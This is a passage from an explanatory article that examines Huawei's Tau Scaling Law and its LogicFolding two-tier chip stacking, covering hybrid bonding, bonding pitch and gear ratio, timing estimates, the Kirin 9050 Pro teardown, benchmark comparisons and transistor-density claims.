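The 381 chips can therefore be evidence only for the other techniques that the law covers, such as strained silicon. Silicon Semiconductor reports that the keynote also named high-k metal gates, which use a better insulator to control the transistor with less leakage. Other chipmakers have used those for many years too. Designers everywhere also try to shorten the critical path, so almost any modern chip would qualify as "based on" the law. Huawei counted only chips that reached production, so the total leaves out any that failed.

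The number does show that Huawei kept designing chips and getting them made for phones, AI, cars, industry and networks through six years of sanctions. That is impressive, but it is little evidence that τ was a better guide than the measures other companies use. Two days after the keynote, Evertiq's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law as successor to Moore's Law* (2026) noted that nobody outside Huawei had validated the framework and that the wider industry had not adopted it. Even Science and Technology Daily's *Tau Scaling Law* (2026), a favourable article in a Chinese state newspaper, treats the law's use in different settings as an open question.

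### A target for the industry

It may be unfair to hold the law to Dennard's standard. He Tingbo calls the May paper a "perspective", the usual name for an article that argues for a direction of research, and "both a report from the field and an invitation". In September, she describes the law as "a campaign to drive τ down generation after generation", which no test could falsify. Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC, quoted in Fortune, similarly said that the law summarises current trends and that Huawei seems to be the first company to turn them into a coherent theory.

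Moore's Law was largely a target too. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that chips depend on many companies whose work has to fit together, although none can see everything the others are doing. With a shared target, each company knows what to aim for. Mody adds that people repeatedly reformulated Moore's Law to keep it accurate. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) presents it as an idea that changes form and so cannot end.

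At any given moment, Moore's Law had a number and a date, which made it useful for coordination. A maker of lithography machines could work out how fine a line its customers would want in two years. The same company wouldn't know what to build if Huawei told it to reduce τ by a factor that depends on the application.

Huawei's plans for LogicFolding are much easier to test. In the September paper, He Tingbo gives the spacing of the contacts that join the two layers of a folded chip as 1.5 µm in 2026 and 1 µm in the 2027 chips, and she expects 0.72 µm within three years. Equipment makers can design for those figures, and anyone who cuts open the chips can check them.

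## How does stacking a circuit in two tiers shorten its wires?

LogicFolding divides a circuit between two stacked layers of transistors, called tiers, so each tier covers about half the area of the flat circuit. Gates that were far apart end up closer together, some directly above others. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes signals that used to cross hundreds of micrometres of silicon and now travel a few micrometres up or down.

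### From a flat design to a bonded pair

Timing software first lists the paths that take longer than the target clock cycle, which is 323 picoseconds (ps) in the first folded phone chip. Folding mainly helps slow paths with long wires and does little for paths that are slow because they have too many gates.

Designers then assign the gates on these paths to the upper or lower tier. Suppose gate A drives gate B through 200 µm of wire. If B moves to the other tier, directly above A, nearly all of that wire disappears. But B may also connect to gates that used to sit next to it, and those signals now have to change tiers too. Moving one gate can shorten one path and lengthen another, so the software has to evaluate all the paths together.

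The factory makes the two tiers on separate wafers, each with its own transistors and layers of metal wiring. The top layer of each wafer is a grid of copper contacts set in an insulator and polished flat. The factory turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other and presses them together. The insulators stick to each other, and heating the pair makes the copper expand and fuse. This process, called hybrid bonding, uses no solder, so the contacts can be much smaller and closer together than solder bumps.

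The wiring of both tiers is now in the middle, with silicon on the outside. To bring in power and signals from the rest of the phone, the factory thins one wafer and runs vertical conductors called through-silicon vias (TSVs) through it. Signals between the two tiers don't need TSVs because they go through the bonded contacts.

Huawei could in principle have built the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, a method called sequential 3D integration. In July, He Tingbo explained why it didn't, as translated in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026). The sequential method would allow the finest division of a circuit, down to single transistors, but the heat needed to make the upper layer can damage the lower one. Wafer bonding avoids this damage because the factory finishes both sets of transistors before joining them.

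### Whole blocks, split blocks and single cells

Stacking chips doesn't always shorten the wires that limit the clock. The result depends on how finely designers divide the circuit.

Designers can put whole blocks on different tiers, such as a memory above a processor core. This shortens the wires between the blocks but not the wires inside each block. AMD's stacked cache memory works this way, as techsoda notes in a comparison with Huawei's method.

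Designers can also split a block between the tiers. They might put a memory's storage cells on one tier and its control circuits on the other, or divide up the units of a processor core. This shortens some wires inside the block, but the wiring within a unit that stays whole, such as an adder, is still laid out on a single tier.

The finest division Huawei proposes is by logic cell, a ready-made gate or flip-flop that design software places in rows. A large block can have millions of cells. If the software can put any cell on either tier, two successive gates on a path can sit one above the other. He Tingbo writes that designers can then treat the boundary between the wafers "as if it were an additional metal layer."

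The July version describes the move from blocks to cells as a change from a discrete problem to a continuous one. Strictly speaking, the problem is still discrete, because each cell must go on one tier or the other, but there are far more possible arrangements. Twenty blocks can be divided between two tiers in about a million ways, and engineers can rule out most of them by hand. For a million cells, the number of ways has about 300,000 digits. Only software can search that many, and it will find a good arrangement rather than a provably best one.

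Huawei has not yet applied division by cell to a whole chip. The May paper lists it among the capabilities that design software still needs for "full-scale" folding, and the first product is folded only along selected critical paths. According to Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, a teardown found mostly cache memory and input/output circuits on the lower die. This raises the question of how much logic Huawei folded.

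### Why the sides shrink by 29%

Take a square block with sides of 1 mm. If designers fold it into two equal tiers, each tier has half the area, so its sides are 1/√2 mm, or about 0.71 mm. The reduction is

1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%

Wires on a chip run parallel to its sides, so a wire between opposite corners of the block shrinks from 2 mm to 1.41 mm. The average distance between two random points falls from 0.67 mm to 0.47 mm. Crossing between the tiers adds only a few micrometres.

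This 29% is close to the 30% cut in wire length that He Tingbo reported in May for "a representative processing core", but the 30% may not cover all of the core's wires. Silicon Semiconductor's report on the keynote applies it to the clock tree, the branching network that carries the clock signal to the flip-flops. The September paper on ChinaXiv reports a 28% cut in the clock wiring of one module and, separately, a cut of about 20% in the wiring of a typical core.

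A clock tree has to reach every part of a block, so its length should closely follow the block's dimensions. Many other wires join neighbouring cells, and folding doesn't make the cells smaller, so those wires can't get much shorter. For ordinary wiring, 20% is probably the better figure.

Individual wires can shrink by much more than 29%. That figure applies when the layout keeps its proportions, but designers can rearrange the layout to put one end of a troublesome wire almost directly above the other. TrendForce reports cuts of as much as 70% on some critical paths.

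### Why the clock speed rose by only 13%

According to the July version, Huawei measured the nearly 13% rise in top clock speed, from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz, at room temperature and 1.1 volts. The flat 2025 chip also ran at 1.1 volts in Huawei's power comparison, so a higher voltage probably doesn't explain the gain.

The gain is smaller than the cut in wire length because wires account for only part of each clock cycle. A simple model can illustrate this. Suppose that the wires on the critical path became 30% shorter, that their delay fell in proportion (as it does in wires with well-placed repeaters), and that everything else took as long as before. The clock cycle fell from 364 to 323 ps, a saving of 41 ps. If that is 30% of the original wire delay, the wires took about 137 ps, or 38% of the cycle:

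- Flat: 137 ps for wires + 227 ps for everything else = 364 ps
- Folded: 96 ps for wires + 227 ps for everything else = 323 ps

This is only an illustration, because Huawei hasn't said how much of the delay in any Kirin path comes from wires. But 38% is a plausible share, close to the 36% that Wang and colleagues calculated for the Rocket processor core.

Other assumptions fit the same clock gain:

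| Wires on the critical path | Fall in wire delay | Share of the old cycle that wires must have taken |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter, with repeaters | 20% | 56% |
| 30% shorter, with repeaters | 30% | 38% |
| 30% shorter, without repeaters | 51% | 22% |
| 70% shorter, with repeaters | 70% | 16% |

We therefore can't work out from the clock speed alone how much the critical wires shrank. The model also leaves out that a gate switches faster when it has less wire to charge. Counting that effect would lower the shares in the last column.

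### The gear ratio

How freely designers can move cells between tiers depends on the spacing of the contacts. He Tingbo compares this spacing, the bonding pitch, with the pitch of the wires in the top metal layer, and calls the result the gear ratio. For the first folded chip it is

1.5 µm / 0.72 µm ≈ 2.1

The top metal layer thus has about two wires for every row of contacts. A wire that needs to change tiers may have to run sideways to reach a free contact, and then back on the other tier. He Tingbo calls the tangle formed by many such detours a "bird-cage". The detours take up wiring space and cancel part of the saving from the fold.

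She wants a gear ratio below about 3, and ideally 1. At 1, each wire can meet a contact directly above it, and the detours nearly disappear. With a much higher ratio, there are too few contacts to divide a circuit cell by cell, so designers have to move whole blocks. The threshold of 3 is Huawei's rule of thumb, and the May paper doesn't derive it or compare circuits with different ratios.

The pitch also determines how many contacts fit on the chip. At 1.5 µm, 667 contacts fit along each millimetre, or about 444,000 per square millimetre. The September paper on ChinaXiv gives roughly 500,000.

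He Tingbo compares the contacts to lifts in a building. According to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), the chip has 50 million contacts, but only 5 to 10 million carry signals and the rest are for power. TrendForce reports that the September paper puts the signal share at 10–15%, or 5 to 7.5 million contacts.

Fifty million contacts at 444,000 per square millimetre would cover about 113 mm², a normal size for a phone processor. The total therefore probably includes every position on a grid that covers the whole chip, whether or not the circuit underneath is folded. The number of signal contacts better indicates how closely the tiers are integrated, although some of those may also join separate blocks.

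Cells also have to share the contacts. At the density Huawei gives for its flat 2025 chip, 155 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly 350 transistors fit into the 2.25 µm² of silicon per contact. Only one contact in seven to ten carries a signal, so each tier has one signal contact for every 2,300 to 3,500 transistors. A simple two-input gate has four transistors, so most connections between gates must stay within one tier, even in a circuit that designers divide cell by cell. The software has to reserve the crossings for the wires where they help most.

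Huawei plans to add contacts quickly. The table below lists Huawei's pitches and totals. The other two columns follow from the pitch if the top metal stays at 0.72 µm.

| Bonding pitch | When | Gear ratio | Contacts per mm² | Contacts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 µm | 2026 | 2.1 | 444,000 | about 50 million |
| 1 µm | 2027 | 1.4 | 1 million | over 100 million |
| 0.72 µm | within three years | 1.0 | 1.9 million | over 200 million |
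| 0.48 µm | later | 0.67 | 4.3 million | not given |

Spaced 0.48 µm apart, the contacts would be closer together than the top wires. CTB with Zhou Zhou writes that the contacts could then connect directly to the finest metal layers. It would be safer to say "finer" layers, because the finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are only tens of nanometres apart, much closer than the contacts.

### What each crossing costs

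Every vertical connection adds resistance and capacitance, so folding a circuit is worthwhile only if it saves more delay than the connections add. He Tingbo writes that folding already meets this condition for critical paths in phone chips and for memory. Elsewhere, whether it does depends on the workload and will change as the bonding pitch shrinks.

The May paper gives no resistance or capacitance for a contact, so outsiders can't calculate the limit. The copper is probably not the main problem, since a solid copper contact 0.75 µm wide and 2 µm tall would have a resistance of about 0.06 Ω, while a single micrometre of wire in the middle layers of an advanced chip can have 26 Ω. But the signal also has to pass through the metal layers of both tiers, and each layer adds some resistance and capacitance.

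Suppose that the complete crossing adds 2 ps and folding halves the length of a wire. In those middle layers, folding a 100 µm wire cuts its delay from about 16 ps to about 4 ps, a net saving of about 10 ps after the crossing. A 20 µm wire has a delay of only 0.6 ps, so folding it would make the path slower. Folding makes no difference to the total delay at a length of about 40 µm. The 2 ps is assumed, but with any real crossing delay, folding would still slow down sufficiently short wires. A path that crosses to the other tier and back incurs that delay twice.

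TSVs take up silicon, and designers also leave a keep-out zone around each one, because drilling and filling it puts stress on the surrounding crystal and changes how nearby transistors behave. Huawei's TSVs are less than 1.5 µm wide and less than 6 µm apart. The May paper also gives the keep-out zone as under 1.5 µm, but doesn't specify whether this is the width of the entire zone or of the margin around the TSV. At a spacing of 6 µm, the zones would take up about 5% of the silicon in the die that the TSVs pass through if 1.5 µm is the entire width, and about 44% if it is the margin. Huawei has little reason to pack TSVs that tightly across a whole die, but the difference matters wherever it needs many of them.

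The wafers also have to line up, and Huawei's limit for misalignment is 0.5 µm. If each contact is half as wide as the pitch, a contact in the first folded chip is 0.75 µm wide, and at that limit only a third of its width touches the contact opposite. At a pitch of 1 µm, contacts of the same proportion would miss each other completely with the same error. Huawei therefore has to align the wafers more precisely as it reduces the pitch, and the equipment for that is part of the manufacturing problem.

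Splitting a circuit across two wafers also makes its timing less predictable, because transistors on different wafers vary more than transistors on the same wafer. Half of a path may be faster than the designers expected and the other half slower. He Tingbo writes that this mostly affects the clock network and hold time, which is how long a flip-flop's input must stay unchanged after a clock tick. If a signal from a fast gate arrives too early, it can overwrite a value before the flip-flop has stored it. Slowing the clock doesn't fix this, so designers have to add safety margins, which use up some of the time that folding saves.

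### Huawei's results, circuit by circuit

In the representative core, folding cut clock skew by 25% and the number of clock buffers, the repeaters of the clock network, by more than 50%. In one module described in the September paper, the number of buffers fell 56%, from about 43,600 to 19,000.

That is twice the 28% cut in the module's clock wiring. If buffer spacing had stayed the same, the number of buffers would have fallen only about as much as the wire length. Huawei must also have changed the network itself, perhaps by using fewer branching stages or stronger buffers, but the published figures don't separate the effect of such changes from that of folding.

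He Tingbo doesn't give the skew in picoseconds. In the small Ibex processor that Ali and colleagues simulated, the skew was about 15 ps. A 25% cut would save about 4 ps, or roughly 1% of the folded chip's clock cycle. That is useful but small next to the 41 ps that Huawei removed in total.

Adjusting the clock skew after manufacture had a larger effect, adding more than 5% to the performance of the system-on-chip (SoC), the single die that holds a phone's main processors. Circuits that make this adjustment can delay the clock slightly at chosen flip-flops, which gives a slow path more time and leaves less for a neighbouring path that has time to spare. The method also helps correct differences between the two wafers.

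A flat chip can use the same method, though, and He Tingbo describes the 5% as an independent contribution. She doesn't say whether the 13% gain in clock speed includes it. If it does, and if all of the 5% went into clock speed, only about 7% is left for shorter wires and everything else. In the simple model with 30% shorter wires, wires would then account for 23% of the old cycle instead of 38%.

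The largest speed gain is in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. An SRAM array is a grid of storage cells. A word line runs along each row and selects it, and a bit line runs down each column and carries the data out. Both lines get longer as the memory grows. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Huawei said in the keynote that interconnect and communication cause more than 70% of the delay in a one-megabit array. Folding stacks parts of the memory on top of each other, which shortens the lines. Huawei reports that this raises the operating frequency by more than 40% and reduces the energy used per bit.

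These two SRAM figures are consistent. A 40% higher frequency means each cycle is 29% shorter. If wires cause 70% of the delay, their delay has to fall by about 41% to produce that gain. A fold that makes every line 29% shorter would cut the delay by 29% in wires with repeaters and by 50% in bare wires, and the required 41% lies between the two. The large share of delay that wires cause in memory also explains why it gains so much more than a processor core, where gates take up more of the cycle.

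Huawei also folded part of the network-on-chip, the shared routes by which blocks exchange data. This cut the footprint of one high-speed data path by 55% and made its power supply more stable. Most of the footprint reduction comes from stacking, since placing half of a circuit above the other half cuts its footprint by 50%. The total silicon area across both tiers fell by only about a tenth.

The May paper doesn't include enough detail for engineers outside Huawei to reproduce these results. It omits how the software assigns cells to tiers, which core is the "representative" one, and how long that core's wires were before and after stacking. He Tingbo wrote in May that Huawei had preliminary tools and would publish its methods "in the coming months". The July version has a longer argument for a low gear ratio but still doesn't include the LogicFolding procedure.

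Another weakness is that the July version compares the folded chip with the previous year's Kirin 9030 Pro. Both use the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors can't explain the difference, but a year of other design work could. A fairer test would be to lay out the same core twice, once flat with the best repeaters and once folded, and compare the slowest paths.

### Three tiers and more

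He Tingbo expects folding to spread from selected critical paths to entire circuits over the next decade, with three, four or more tiers in a package. Bonding at lower temperatures would make this easier, because the lower tiers have to withstand the heat each time another is added.

Each added tier shortens the sides of a block by less than the one before. With *n* equal tiers, the sides are 1 − 1/√*n* shorter than with one, which is 29% for two tiers, 42% for three and 50% for four. The second tier therefore shortens them more than the third and fourth combined.

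Under the same model, shorter wires alone would probably not get Huawei to its target of 4 gigahertz in 2029. At that speed a clock cycle lasts 250 ps. If everything except the wires still takes 227 ps, only 23 ps remain for the wires, compared with 137 ps in the flat chip. Four tiers would cut the wire delay to about 68 ps and raise the clock speed to about 3.4 gigahertz. To reach 4 gigahertz, Huawei would also need faster gates, fewer gates on each path, or critical wires that shrink much more than the average.

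A third tier also needs a different kind of connection, because only two wafers can meet face to face. The third has to go on the back of one of them, so its signals have to pass through the silicon in TSVs. With TSVs 6 µm apart, the gear ratio at that boundary would be about 8, far above Huawei's limit of 3. Unless TSVs can be placed much closer together, designers could divide a circuit cell by cell only between the two tiers that face each other, and would have to put whole blocks on the third.

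In the first folded chip, the TSVs end just one step below the top metal layer, so they take up space in nearly all the wiring layers. Huawei also plans to end them lower, at M6, the sixth metal layer, which would free more than 30% of the wiring space in the upper layers, as TrendForce also reports from the July version. Designers need that space for the long, fast wires that remain after folding and for the detours to the contacts.

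## What is inside the first LogicFolding chip, and how fast is it?

The Kirin 9050 Pro, the first processor Huawei sells with LogicFolding, has two bonded dies of equal size. The upper die does most of the computing, and the lower one holds most of the fast memory. In an independent test, the chip's fastest core scored about 14% higher than the one in Huawei's previous flagship chip. Apple's 2025 A19 Pro was almost twice as fast on one core and 24% faster on all cores.

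### The phones that have it

Huawei followed the Mate XT 2 of 7 September with the Mate 90 series on 1 October. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that every phone in the series has a chip "based on" the Tau Scaling Law, but that doesn't mean every chip is folded. Chu's opening sentence attributes logic folding to the whole series, but Chu then specifically describes only the Kirin 9050 Pro, in the Mate 90 Pro Max, as folded. The Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro a Kirin 9035. The series starts at 5,999 yuan, and the Pro Max costs 9,499.

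A buyer can get a "Tau" phone with a flat processor from the Kirin 9030 line, which dates from 2025, before Huawei announced the law. Huawei uses "based on" just as loosely in its count of 381 chips.

By November, Huawei was selling the folded chip in the Mate XT 2, the Mate 90 Pro Max and the luxury Mate 90 RS, according to *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said more models would follow.

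### Two dies of 121 mm²

Geekerwan, a Chinese team that reviews phones on video, had a laboratory slice the chip open and reconstructed the interior in 3D, as Bùi describes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The team found two dies joined by copper-to-copper hybrid bonding. Kurnal Insights, which photographs bare dies, published pictures of both on 30 September. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the size of each die as 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm².

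At a pitch of 1.5 µm, a full grid on a die of that area would have about 54 million contacts, so Huawei's 50 million cover nearly the whole die.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the flat Kirin 9030 measured about 140 mm² in a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Compared with that chip, the folded chip takes up 14% less area but contains 72% more silicon. IT之家 instead compares the folded chip with a Kirin 9030S of 122 mm², which would make the increase in silicon 98%.

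Power and outside signals enter through the lower die. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs there and estimated that their keep-out zones take up about 8% of its usable area. If nearly all of the die counts as usable, that is about 120 µm² per TSV. The May paper describes TSVs less than 6 µm apart, which would leave each one at most 36 µm². The phone chip's TSVs or their keep-out zones are probably much larger than those in the paper, though Geekerwan's 8% may also include space between groups of TSVs.

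The chip has roughly 660 TSVs per square millimetre, and the bonded contacts between its tiers outnumber them by more than 600 to one.

### How much of the logic is folded?

According to IT之家, one die holds the computing logic and the other holds SRAM and caches. That sounds more like AMD's stacked cache, 3D V-Cache, than a folded circuit, which is why Downing asks how much logic Huawei has stacked.

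Bùi's account of the layout is more favourable to Huawei. Each major block spans both dies. The prime core is the fastest of the chip's nine CPU cores. Most of its execution units, which do the calculations, are on the upper die. Its L1 and L2 caches, the two memories closest to the core, are on the lower die, directly under the load/store units that read from and write to them. Huawei divided the graphics, image and AI processors and the modem in a similar way.

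At a technical briefing in October, Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, said the route between a CPU core and its L1 and L2 caches is a typical critical path. He said folding lets designers spread the circuits on that route over both layers, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

To read from the L1 cache, the core computes an address, sends it to the memory, selects the right row of cells and brings the data back. Programs do this constantly, so a delay here slows almost everything. In a flat core, the memory lies beside the execution units, and signals must travel far to reach its far end. Placing the memory underneath removes much of that sideways distance.

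Huawei moved the caches that the core uses all the time, which its much denser contacts make practical. AMD instead stacks extra L3 cache, which a core checks only when its data isn't in L1 or L2. The extra cache reduces accesses to the much slower main memory, but it doesn't shorten the routes inside the core.

Still, the teardown doesn't show the folding that He Tingbo's papers describe in most detail, where software can place any two successive gates on different tiers. Huawei seems to have split its blocks mainly between logic and memory. The lower die has some logic, because a cache needs circuits to select rows and check whether it has the requested data, and because only "most" of the execution units are on the upper die. Die photographs can't reveal how much more logic is there, because they show blocks hundreds of micrometres wide, while a single gate is less than one micrometre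 across.

The chip therefore fits He Tingbo's description in May of a first product folded only along selected critical paths. In Li and Ma (2026), *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications overstates the folding by calling the chip the first flagship phone chip to "fully integrate" it. Even an enthusiastic column by 前HR随笔 (2026), *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？*, says the folding is limited to key modules.

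### An older process underneath

Geekerwan identified the upper die as made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and the lower die as made on the older N+2. IT之家 reports that an online commentator who had studied Kurnal's photographs reached the same conclusion. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed either process.

The process node of the new chip's lower die matters because Huawei claims its gains "at a fixed device node", according to techsoda's account of the July version. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) also describes Huawei's density gain as being "at the same process node". *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (TechInsights, 2025) established that the flat chip in the comparison is on N+3. If the new chip's lower die is on N+2, the comparison was not at a fixed node.

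But Ahmad and Wagner measured the cells that make up SMIC's logic and found that cell height and gate spacing are both about 9.5% smaller on N+3 than on N+2. A cell on N+3 therefore takes up about 18% less area. Huawei would have made half of its silicon on a process with larger transistors than the previous chip had, so smaller transistors are even less likely to explain the gains.

The older process probably has little effect on clock speed, because most execution units are still on N+3, as before, and memory cells usually gain less than logic from a new process. The comparison is also uncertain because the factory could have made its transistors faster in the year between the two chips without renaming the process. To rule this out, a laboratory would have to measure transistors from both chips, but the detailed measurements by TechInsights and SemiAnalysis are of the flat chip.

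Besides shortening wires, stacking lets Huawei use two manufacturing processes in one chip. Huawei can reserve SMIC's best process for the circuits that gain most from it, whereas the execution units and caches on a flat chip have to share one process.

### What the 42% measures

At the September launch, Huawei's main performance figure was a gain of 42%. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) specifies that this figure compares the performance of the whole Mate XT 2 with that of the Mate XTs, Huawei's previous tri-fold phone. Li and Ma quote Huawei as saying that software, hardware, chips and cloud computing all contributed. The older phone has a Kirin 9020 (TrendForce, 2026), so the comparison skips the Kirin 9030 Pro.

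The launch figures for the chip itself were gains of 24% in single-core performance, 52% in multi-core performance and 142% in graphics, probably over the Kirin 9020. SemiAnalysis found the Kirin 9030 Pro 70% to 79% faster than the 9020 in two graphics benchmarks, and Huawei claims another 40% for the new chip over the 9030 Pro. Together, these imply a gain of 138% to 151% over the 9020, which is consistent with the 142% launch figure.

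The 24% gain on one core may come entirely from a faster clock. Ahmad and Wagner give the top speed of the 9020 as 2.5 gigahertz, although Huawei's table lists 2.65. Going from 2.5 to 3.1 gigahertz is a gain of exactly 24%.

Huawei's October figures, reported by 雷峰网, compare the Mate 90 Pro Max with the Mate 80 Pro Max. The CPU clock rose 12.7%, to the 3.1 gigahertz Huawei had promised. CPU performance rose 25%, graphics performance 40% and AI processor speed 140%.

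### Benchmark scores

Geekerwan first tested the chip in the Mate XT 2 with Geekbench 7, which times common computing tasks on one core and then on all of them. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) lists the scores. The table adds a comparison of each chip with the new Kirin.

| Chip | One core | Compared with 9050 Pro | All cores | Compared with 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | +89% | 10,099 | +24% |
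| Apple A17 Pro | 2,725 | +50% | 7,784 | −5% |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | +39% | 8,571 | +5% |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 1,987 | +10% | 7,126 | −13% |
| **Kirin 9050 Pro** | 1,813 | – | 8,159 | – |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | −12% | 6,802 | −17% |

The new Kirin beats its predecessor by 14% on one core and 20% on all cores. The table leaves out the newest rival chips then on sale. Qualcomm and MediaTek had both released faster ones than those listed, and Liu Wei says Apple's latest are made on TSMC's 2 nm process.

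快科技 says the scores understate the chip's performance. Geekbench 7 was not yet adapted to HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, so the larger cores ran at a lower clock speed during the test. The thin Mate XT 2 also couldn't shed enough heat for the chip to run at full speed. 快科技 estimates that real performance is 10% to 15% higher. On one core, that would put the Kirin level with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 or slightly ahead, but the A19 Pro would still be at least 64% faster.

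It's also unclear whether the chip in the first test was exactly the same as the one in the Mate 90 Pro Max. 快科技 uses the names Kirin 9050 and 9050 Pro interchangeably, while according to TechWeb's *跳出摩尔定律* (2026), the first test used a standard Mate XT 2 with a plain Kirin 9050.

Bernstein analysts cited by IT之家 estimate that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap to Apple from about four years to three. The scores support this only for multi-core work, where the Kirin is slightly ahead of the A17 Pro, which came out three years earlier. On a single core, the A17 Pro is 50% faster.

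Ahmad and Wagner compared the prime core of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro with the fastest core in Apple's M5, a chip for laptops and tablets. Apple's core was 2.7 times as fast overall because it did 60% more work in each clock cycle and ran at a higher clock speed. If the folded chip does the same work per cycle as its predecessor at a 12.7% higher clock, Apple's lead falls to about 2.4 times. To close the remaining gap, Huawei would need a core that does more work per cycle and a much faster clock.

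### Games

TechWeb reports Geekerwan's results for the Mate 90 Pro Max in three demanding games. Geekerwan compared whole phones, so the measured power includes the screen and all other components.

In *Genshin Impact* at 890p, the phone held a steady 60 frames per second while using 4.2 watts. TechWeb reports that this was better than its predecessor's result at a lower resolution. The phone was also more efficient than some phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and close to the iPhone 17 Pro Max, which has the A19 Pro. This result can't show which chip is fastest, because it compares the power use of phones that all hold 60 frames per second.

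*Wuthering Waves* ran at only 648p, about half the pixels per frame of 890p. The frame rate was much higher than on the Mate 80 Pro Max, and the phone used less power. TechWeb ranks the result above some phones with MediaTek's Dimensity 9500. In *Neverness to Everness*, the new phone averaged at least ten more frames per second than its predecessor while using about 0.4 watts more. That put it nearly level with phones using the Dimensity 9500 and the Snapdragon 8 Elite.

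These results are much better than the single-core scores would suggest, probably because games depend heavily on the graphics processor. But TechWeb doesn't give the rivals' resolutions, and drawing fewer pixels takes less processing. The comparison with the Mate 80 Pro Max is safer where the resolution is the same or higher, but the two phones may also differ in cooling and in how well the games fit their software. Some features for smoother or richer graphics, including ray tracing, didn't yet work on the new chip in these games, so later updates could raise or lower the results.

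Geekerwan also found the chip ahead of Google's Tensor G6 in multi-core CPU performance and graphics efficiency. TSMC makes the Tensor on N3P, a 3 nm process far more advanced than any of SMIC's. A better process evidently doesn't guarantee a faster chip, and Huawei's chip uses a lot of silicon.

### What folding can explain

Huawei attributes the chip's gains over the Kirin 9030 Pro to the combination of folding and a new architecture. The other known changes help in estimating how much each contributed.

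| | Huawei's claimed gain | What changed besides folding |
|---|---|---|
| Top CPU clock speed | 12.7% | Clock adjustment after manufacture |
| CPU performance | 25% | Six large cores below the prime core instead of four |
| Graphics performance | 40% | More compute units, larger caches |
| AI processor speed | 140% | Four large cores instead of one large and two small |

The increase in clock speed is the improvement most plausibly due to folding. 快科技 reports that Huawei didn't greatly change the CPU's design, so shorter wires and the clock adjustment are the most likely causes. The single-core score is consistent with this, since it rose 14%, barely more than the clock speed. But if the operating system slowed only the new chip during the test, and its true gain is nearer 25%, then the clock speed accounts for about half of the gain and the core must also do more work per cycle.

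With all cores running, the new chip has more processing resources than the old one. According to TechWeb, Huawei replaced the old chip's four large cores with two built for performance and four for efficiency, and cut the number of small cores to two. Seven of the nine cores use hyper-threading, which lets each work on two streams of instructions at once, so the chip can handle 16 streams in total. These are ordinary design choices that a flat chip could also use.

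Most of the graphics processor's gain probably comes from having more compute units, the identical blocks that share the work of drawing a frame. 前HR随笔 writes that Huawei doubled their number. If the baseline is again the Kirin 9020, which had four, the new chip has eight. The Kirin 9030 Pro had six, so a third more units would account for most of the 40% gain. Larger caches, a faster clock and shorter wires together would add only about 5%.

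The AI processor's speed gain seems to come entirely from having more and larger cores, not from a faster clock. Geekerwan measured 67.7 trillion operations per second, close to the theoretical peak of 70 trillion and well above the old chip's 29 trillion. In the September paper, the new processor matches the old one's 29 trillion at a clock speed 63% lower. If its throughput rises in proportion to clock speed, it needs only about 89% of the old clock speed to reach 70 trillion.

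The second die provides the extra silicon that the larger graphics and AI processors need. Putting the caches on the lower die leaves more room on the upper die for circuits that calculate. A flat chip could fit the same circuits on 241 mm² of silicon, but it would take up twice the space in the phone and need longer wires. Stacking made these gains practical, but mostly by fitting in more transistors, as chipmakers have always done, and less by reducing delay.

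Some of the chip's most advertised abilities come from software. Huawei says the phone can run an AI model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 15 gigabytes of memory, more than a phone can spare. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each step. According to 雷峰网, Huawei keeps the most used parts in working memory and the rest in slower storage, so the model needs less than 2.5 gigabytes of extra memory. This method would also work on a flat chip.

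The camera is a clearer case of saving time, though again not through folding. Huawei put a small AI processor inside the image processor, so video frames spend less time waiting for the main AI processor. 雷峰网 reports that the processing delay stays below 16.7 milliseconds, the time for each frame at 60 frames per second. This counts as τ scaling at the chip level by Huawei's definition.

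## What do "238 million transistors per square millimetre" and "1.4 nm equivalent" mean?

The Kirin 9050 Pro's extra density comes from a second layer of silicon, not from smaller transistors. Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) combines both layers and uses a formula that gives higher numbers than the one most analysts use. With the usual formula, the chip has about 175 MTr/mm², or 88 per layer.

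"1.4 nm equivalent" is Huawei's target for 2031. It refers only to density, and Huawei would need at least three layers to reach it with its current manufacturing process.

### Two formulas for density

To compare the transistor density of manufacturing processes, analysts start from the size of the logic cells. Simply dividing a chip's transistor count by its area gives a result that depends heavily on what the chip does, because memory packs transistors tightly and the circuits that send signals off the chip take up a lot of room.

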